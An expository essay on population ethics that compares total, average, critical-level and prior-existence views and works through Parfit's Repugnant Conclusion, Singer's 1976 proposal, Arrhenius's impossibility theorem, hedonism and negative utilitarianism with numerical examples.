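Whether a new hen makes up for a dead one depends on how the goodness of an outcome varies with the number of individuals in it and how well they live. Philosophers call this subject population ethics. Let wᵢ be the well-being in individual *i*'s whole life, which for a hedonist is the pleasure balance, let *n* be the number of individuals, and let a life at 0 be neutral. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give formulas for three views about the value V of a population, which come to this:

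- Total view: V = Σ wᵢ
- Average view: V = (Σ wᵢ) / n
- Critical-level view: V = Σ (wᵢ − c)

The constant *c* is a critical level, usually above zero, and adding a life makes the outcome better only if that life's well-being exceeds it. The prior-existence view, which counts only those who will exist whichever option is chosen, has no such formula because it compares options instead of giving each population a value of its own.

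The total, average and critical-level views rank outcomes in the same order when the number of individuals is fixed, but can rank them differently when it changes. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, ten billion people are at level 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On a critical-level view with the level set at 1, there would have to be more than 20 billion. On the average view, no number is enough, since the average would stay below 1.5. The prior-existence view doesn't count the new people.

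### The Repugnant Conclusion

Hedonic utilitarians have usually held the total view. Suppose 10 billion people could live at level 80, for a total of 800 billion points, or a trillion people could live at level 1, for a total of 1,000 billion. The total view implies that the trillion lives are the better outcome, though each is barely worth living. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is the general claim that for any population of excellent lives, some larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit compares this to the way the greatest mass of milk might be in a huge heap of bottles with one drop in each. He also compares the trillion people with Nozick's utility monster, which has an enormous total in one life instead of a tiny amount in each of many.

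Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion. Parfit's mere addition argument compares three populations, illustrated with numbers in the table.

| | Who exists | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 80, and 990 billion others at 0.1 | 899 billion | 0.899 |
| Z | The same trillion people as in A+, all at 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |

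The argument has three steps:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The original people are just as well off, and the others have lives worth living and harm nobody.
2. Z is better than A+. The same people exist, and they have more well-being in total and share it equally.
3. So Z is not worse than A. If A were better than Z, it would also be better than A+, which the first step denies.

Even someone who cares only about averages has to accept the second step. People who resist the argument usually reject the first step, saying that the inequality in A+ makes it worse than A. Parfit pointed out that the worse-off people in A+ would, if anything, be glad of this inequality, because otherwise they would never have been born.

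In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) gives a version that is harder to reject. The first world has some number of people at level 100. The second has the same number at 200, plus a million times as many at 1. In the third, everyone is at 2. The first move doubles the well-being of the best-off group, so it is very hard to deny that it is an improvement. The second move nearly doubles the total and removes all inequality. If both moves make things better, a vast population at level 2 is better than a much smaller one at level 100.

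### What each escape costs

On the average view, A is far better than Z. But suppose there are 100 people at level 100. Adding one person in torment at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding 100 people with good lives at 50 lowers it to 75, so the average view implies that adding the tormented person is better. And if the first 100 people were all at −100, adding someone at −90 would count as an improvement because it would raise the average.

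The average view may not even avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in our world, because the average has to include everyone who exists whatever we do. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as this background population grows, the average view's rankings come to match those of a critical-level view whose critical level is the background average. Suppose a quadrillion animals have lived, and their lives averaged exactly zero. Adding 10 billion people at 80 would then raise the overall average by about 0.0008, and adding a trillion at 1 would raise it by about 0.001, so the average view again favors the trillion drab lives. A hedonic utilitarian who prefers averages can't leave the animals out, since she thinks their pleasures and pains count as much as ours.

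Critical-level views have a different problem. If *c* is 5, a hundred lives at level 1 have a value of 100 × (1 − 5) = −400, and ten lives at −30 have a value of 10 × (−30 − 5) = −350. On this view, then, creating ten people whose lives are worse than nothing would be better than creating a hundred whose lives are worth living. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit thinks the name is unfair to people who would regret creating anyone in either group, but says he "cannot see how this view could be true".

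One can soften the view by treating lives between 0 and 5 as adding nothing. But then, as far as these extra people are concerned, it would be no worse if their lives were only just above 0 when they could have been nearly 5. Parfit calls this the Callous Conclusion. A critical level also doesn't remove the original problem. With *c* at 5, the 10 billion people at 80 are worth 750 billion points, and any population of more than 750 billion people at level 6 is worth more. How repugnant this is depends on how good a life at level 6 is.

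Some philosophers suggest that each extra good life adds less value than the one before, so that their total value never passes some limit. Parfit objects that suffering can't work like this, because the badness of another wretched life does not shrink when there are already many. But limiting only the value of good lives creates another problem, because a good society can then become bad just by growing, even if the proportion of terrible lives stays the same. Suppose good lives can never add up to more than 1,000 points, each terrible life counts for −10, and one life in a million is terrible. A society of 10 million contains ten terrible lives and has a value of nearly 900. A society of a billion contains a thousand terrible lives and has a value of at most −9,000, so on this view it would be better if nobody in it had ever lived.

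The prior-existence view avoids the conclusion whenever the two populations have no members in common, because it then doesn't evaluate either, but this is also its weakness. Singer imagines a choice between burning cheap fuel, which he calls Business as Usual, and a policy of sustainability under which we would live slightly less well. Under Business as Usual, people a few centuries from now would have much worse lives, though still worth living. But the two policies would lead people to travel, work and marry differently, so different individuals would be alive by then. Each of them would exist under only one policy, so their welfare doesn't count on the prior-existence view, which therefore favours Business as Usual. Singer concludes that the view leaves out something vital. His example is hard to dismiss as unusual, because almost any large policy changes who is born. Parfit observed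 that even a fuel crisis alters the timing of many conceptions.

### Singer's 1976 proposal

Singer once thought he had found a way between the total and prior-existence views. Parfit describes the idea in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*. We first work out how many people will exist whichever policy we adopt, even if they would be different individuals under different policies. We then take that many of the best-off people under each policy and judge the policy by how well off they would be. This gives weight to future generations without requiring anyone to fill the world with lives barely worth living.

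Parfit's counterexample involves three possible futures. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Future | Better-off people | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 at 10 | None | 10 |
| Medium | 100 at 11 | 100 at 5 | 8 |
| Large | 200 at 9 | 200 at 3 | 6 |

If the choice is between Small and Medium, 100 people will exist either way, and the best-off 100 do better in Medium, so Medium is better. If it is between Medium and Large, 200 will exist either way, and the best-off 200 average 8 in Medium and 9 in Large, so Large is better. But if it is between Small and Large, the best-off 100 are at 10 in Small and 9 in Large, so Small is better. Each future is worse than one of the others, so the principle gives us no way to choose among them.

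Singer also considered using one fixed number throughout, the smallest population that any policy would produce. Parfit showed that this fails over time. If a population cannot shrink, each doubling sets a new minimum, and the next generation has the same reason to double again. As each generation follows the principle, the population keeps growing and life keeps getting worse, which is close to the result that had made Singer reject the total view.

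In *Twenty Questions*, Singer calls this the most devastating criticism he ever received and says Parfit convinced him that the proposal was indefensible. He is still not sure of the right answer but leans towards the total view, which he says means he has to "swallow" the Repugnant Conclusion. In their book, de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that even someone who finds the prior-existence view more plausible could be wrong, and so should give possible future lives some weight, for example 10 per cent of the weight she gives similar present lives. If preventing human extinction would allow a trillion more people to live, they would then count as much as 100 billion people alive today. A small doubt about the prior-existence view can therefore lead to much the same priorities as the total view.

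### One impossibility theorem

The failures so far could be bad luck, with a better theory still to come. Arrhenius has proved several theorems which suggest otherwise. The one in Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, uses five conditions. In plain terms, and with other things equal, they are:

1. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
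2. General Non-Extreme Priority: if enough people can have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living, this is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off, whatever that person's level.
3. Non-Elitism: if one person is slightly above some level and enough others are below it, it would be at least as good for all of them to be at that level.
4. Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many of those there are.
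5. Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones along with any number of lives barely worth living.

Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The proof applies General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism repeatedly, so that many small trades, each reasonable, add up to large ones that contradict the other three conditions.

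The average and critical-level views violate Weak Non-Sadism, as the examples of tormented people showed. The total view violates Weak Quality Addition, because it implies what Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The earlier world of 10 billion people at 80 has a total of 800 billion. A world with a billion people in agony at −100 and a trillion people at 1 has a total of −100 billion + 1,000 billion = 900 billion, so the total view implies that it is better. Someone who accepts this kind of conclusion about a trillion drab lives may still reject it when a billion tortured lives are added.

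Some of the conditions are open to doubt. Anyone who avoids the conclusion of the mere addition argument by holding that extra good lives can make an excellent world much worse has already given up part of the reason for accepting Weak Non-Sadism. But a later theorem needs only the weaker claim that some population of bad lives would be worse, by itself, than any population of good ones. Critical-level theorists have to deny even that, because if *c* is 5, then for any number of people in agony, a large enough population at level 1 would be worse.

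Another way to avoid the result is to deny that a finite series of slight steps leads from terrible lives to excellent ones. Arrhenius's Non-Elitism condition works one small step at a time, so the trades would stop if they reached a gap that small steps could not cross. Such a gap is more plausible on some theories of well-being than on others.

### What hedonism changes

None of these arguments involves pleasure specifically. Arrhenius says that a hedonist would treat an experience as neutral if it was neither pleasant nor painful, but that people who hold desire or objective list theories can use the same framework with their own accounts of a neutral life. Parfit also defined the total view in terms of the quantity of "whatever makes life worth living". The 80 points could stand for decades of friendship, knowledge and achievement, and the 1 point for a single modest success, and a trillion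 modest successes would have the larger total. Arrhenius's theorem requires only a ranking of populations and a ranking of lives, so it applies even if well-being can't be added up.

Non-utilitarians face these problems too. Parfit remarked in the 1970s that the problems arise for most people who give any weight to a utilitarian principle. Someone who believes in rights and promises may still think that, when these are not at stake, one future for humanity is better than another, and she then needs a way to compare futures with different numbers of people. The Repugnant Conclusion is therefore an objection to a certain way of adding up lives, and someone who gives up hedonism because of it will face it again under her new theory.

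But hedonists lose one reply. Parfit thought that the vast world at level 2 was worse than the unequal one before it because "the best things in life" had gone. It would contain no art or science, no deep loves or friendships, and no morally good people. Like Kraut in the case of the oyster, he held that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, even though each extra life, however simple, makes things somewhat better. An objective list theorist can say this, but for a hedonist, art and love are good only because of the pleasure in them, and the large world has more pleasure. She could agree with Parfit only if some pleasures outranked any amount of others, as Mill believed, and Singer rejects Mill's ranking.

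How much she loses depends on whether Parfit's reply works. His reply faces the same objection as Kraut's, which is that small steps connect the best lives to the poorest. Parfit answers that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Being a doctor may be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer, and this may still be true if the writer is slightly more successful, even though the extra success makes the writer's life better. When comparisons are imprecise in this way, each world in a long series can be no worse than the one before, even though the last is far worse than the first.

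Another of Parfit's examples shows the drawback of his view. In one world, some people have a well-being level of 101 and a million times as many are at 95. In another, all of them are at 99. Parfit has to deny that the second world is better, because the best things in life are slightly worse there. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but defends it as less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. A reader who thinks the second world is obviously better will take this example as a reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion instead.

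A hedonist would have even more trouble with imprecision. Parfit thinks that when two painful ordeals differ greatly in both intensity and length, there is no precise truth about how much worse one is than the other. If he is right, Bentham's sum of pleasures and pains does not exist. Otherwise, one can turn any pleasant life into any other by repeatedly making it a second shorter or a moment slightly duller. So a hedonist has less room than most to claim that there is a gap between excellent and barely tolerable lives.

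Hedonism also implies that worlds of lives barely worth living can be equally good even when the lives are very different. Parfit describes three kinds of life that are barely worth living, or close to it. In the first, people live for a single ecstatic hour. In the second, they live as long as we do and have everything that is good in excellent lives, but almost as much that is bad. In the third, nothing is bad and almost nothing is good, and Parfit once suggested that the only pleasures might be muzak and potatoes. He finds the Repugnant Conclusion much less repugnant when the lives are short and ecstatic. If each life has a balance of +1, a hedonist must treat the three worlds as equally good. She can add that people who accept the conclusion for ecstatic lives but not for lives of muzak and potatoes are evidently reacting to something other than how little well-being each person has.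 Her critics will say that they are reacting to the loss of the best things in life.

The drab lives could be those of animals. In the chapter where he discusses replacing animals, Singer imagines a Happy Sheep Universe, in which the only sentient beings are sheep that graze, play, reproduce and die without suffering. He thinks it obviously better than a universe with no sentient life. A hedonic utilitarian must also think that, with enough sheep, it would be better than a universe of people with friendships, music and meaningful work. An objective list theorist who ranks friendship above grazing can reject that second claim.

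### Accepting the conclusion

Many defenders of the total view accept the Repugnant Conclusion and try to explain why it seems so bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest in their book that our intuitions are unreliable with such large numbers, since they hardly differ between 100 million and 10 billion. Parfit replies that we don't need to picture a trillion people to understand the belief that no number of drab lives would be better. He is right that we can understand it, but we could still be wrong about it for the reason de Lazari-Radek and Singer give. The mere addition argument helps them more, because each of its steps is plausible whether the numbers are in the hundreds or the billions.

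Torbjörn Tännsjö, the Swedish hedonist, argues that we misjudge what a life barely worth living is like. He thinks most people's lives, even comfortable ones, are only a little above the neutral level, because bad moments cancel out most of the good. He concludes that a world of a trillion such people would be much like ours but more populous, and would not be repugnant.

If Tännsjö is right, though, people usually lose very little by dying. Suppose a typical year is worth +0.1 and a wonderful one +5. Saving a woman with forty typical years ahead of her would then add 4, while giving someone else a wonderful year in place of a neutral one would add 5. Tännsjö's claim also fits poorly with what people report. Someone who rates her happiness at 7 out of 10, when the neutral level is 5, puts herself 40 per cent of the way from neutral to the top. Tännsjö could reply that people exaggerate their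 happiness, and they may, but he would need evidence.

In 2021 Tännsjö joined Zuber, Venkatesh and 26 other philosophers, economists and demographers in publishing a short statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, in the journal *Utilitas*. They claim that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion, and that we need not doubt that ethics makes sense just because many plausible principles imply it. They add that other properties of a theory matter too and may be decisive. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion would count in a theory's favour.

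They reached this agreement for different reasons. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, or suspect that readers imagine themselves among the lucky few in the small population. Others see the impossibility theorems as strong arguments that the conclusion is true. Some doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough to give the conclusion a definite meaning. Others point out that nobody will ever have to choose between ten billion excellent lives and an unlimited number of poor ones, and that theories with different answers to that choice may have the same implications for every policy a government could adopt.

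In an online discussion, *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary* (2021), one commenter agreed with every claim in the statement but compared it to a petition, and another said it appealed to authority. Dean Spears, one of the economists who wrote the statement, replied that it takes a substantive position. The critics have a point, since 29 signatures do not make an argument stronger, and the statement mostly summarises earlier work. But Parfit's choice of name had encouraged many philosophers to treat avoiding the conclusion as a test that any theory must pass, so it is informative that so many specialists with different views think a theory can fail the test and still be acceptable.

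### If suffering counts for more

The total view treats a point of pain as cancelling a point of pleasure, which negative utilitarians deny. In the strongest form of their view, only suffering counts, and the best outcome is the one with the least of it. In weaker forms, happiness counts too, but suffering counts for more, or some suffering is so extreme that no happiness can make up for it. If pain counts double, a life with 100 points of pleasure and 60 of pain has a balance of −20 instead of +40, and it would have been better if that person had never lived.

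The philosopher R. N. Smart introduced the name "negative utilitarianism" in 1958, in a reply to Karl Popper, who had urged governments to concentrate on relieving suffering. Smart imagined a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If only suffering counts, the ruler ought to do it. Negative utilitarians usually answer that real attempts to end the world would cause terror and would probably fail, and that people with different values have good reason to cooperate. These are sound practical points, but in Smart's case the method is instant and painless. A classical hedonic utilitarian is in a similar position, but only if the ruler could also replace everyone with happier beings.

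Negative utilitarians can answer Arrhenius. General Non-Extreme Priority allows us to let one person in agony suffer slightly more so that many others can have excellent lives instead of poor ones. Anyone who thinks happiness can't make up for agony will reject that trade, so the theorem is no objection to her view. She also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since no number of mild pleasures will outweigh the suffering of the billion people at −100. Knutsson (2024) does not think population ethics is especially difficult and believes largely correct answers appeared long ago. That is reasonable for someone who gives suffering this kind of priority. But she has to accept that a world of 10 billion wonderful lives would be worse than an empty one if a single person in it suffered badly enough.

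More people think we have a strong reason not to create a child who would be miserable but no comparable reason to create one who would be happy. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. The total view conflicts with it, because a new life at +60 adds as much as a new life at −60 takes away. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) discusses the complaint that utilitarians must therefore have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness would exceed their misery. He found something sophistical in this complaint and argued that utilitarians should try to make people happy rather than create happy people.

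The other half of the asymmetry, that a miserable child's future pain is a reason not to conceive him, is difficult to explain. If a happy child's future pleasure gives no reason to conceive him, because he does not yet exist to miss it, a miserable child's future pain seems to give no reason against. Singer's 1976 answer appealed to effects on others. If we conceive a child whose life will be worse than nothing, we will later have a duty to end that life, and doing so usually causes further harm. Parfit replied that a hospital might keep the child alive, and that studying his illness might even help other patients. Singer would then have had to say that the child's predictable misery did not count at all in his parents' decision whether to have him.

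Suppose we stipulate that bad new lives count and good ones don't. If a couple's child would have a 99 per cent chance of a life at +50 and a 1 per cent chance of a life at −50, the good prospect counts for nothing and the bad one for −0.5. The couple should therefore stay childless unless they or others would gain enough to make up for it. The same reasoning applies to every couple, since every child has some chance of a terrible life. In an essay he was still working on when he died in 2017, Parfit said the bleak view that it is wrong to inflict life on others had been fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. If so, the asymmetry would matter less in practice as the chance of a terrible life fell.

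Surveys suggest that most people do not hold the asymmetry in its strict form. In experiments published in 2022, the psychologist Lucius Caviola and his colleagues asked laypeople to judge imaginary populations. On average, participants thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. But they gave suffering more weight, judging that it would take more than one happy person to make up for each unhappy one. This is roughly the weaker kind of negative utilitarianism, though people may also find it easier to imagine intense misery than equally intense happiness.

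Participants preferred the larger total when the averages were equal and the higher average when the totals were equal. When the two conflicted, their answers fell in between. In some cases they followed the average even when that meant opposing the addition of happy people, or favouring the addition of unhappy people to a population that was even unhappier. Few philosophers would defend those judgements, and participants moved towards the total view when the researchers asked them to reflect rather than go with their first reaction. That shift gives the total view some support, but reflection may simply have led participants to add up the numbers in the survey question, which is not much evidence that adding is the right way to value lives.
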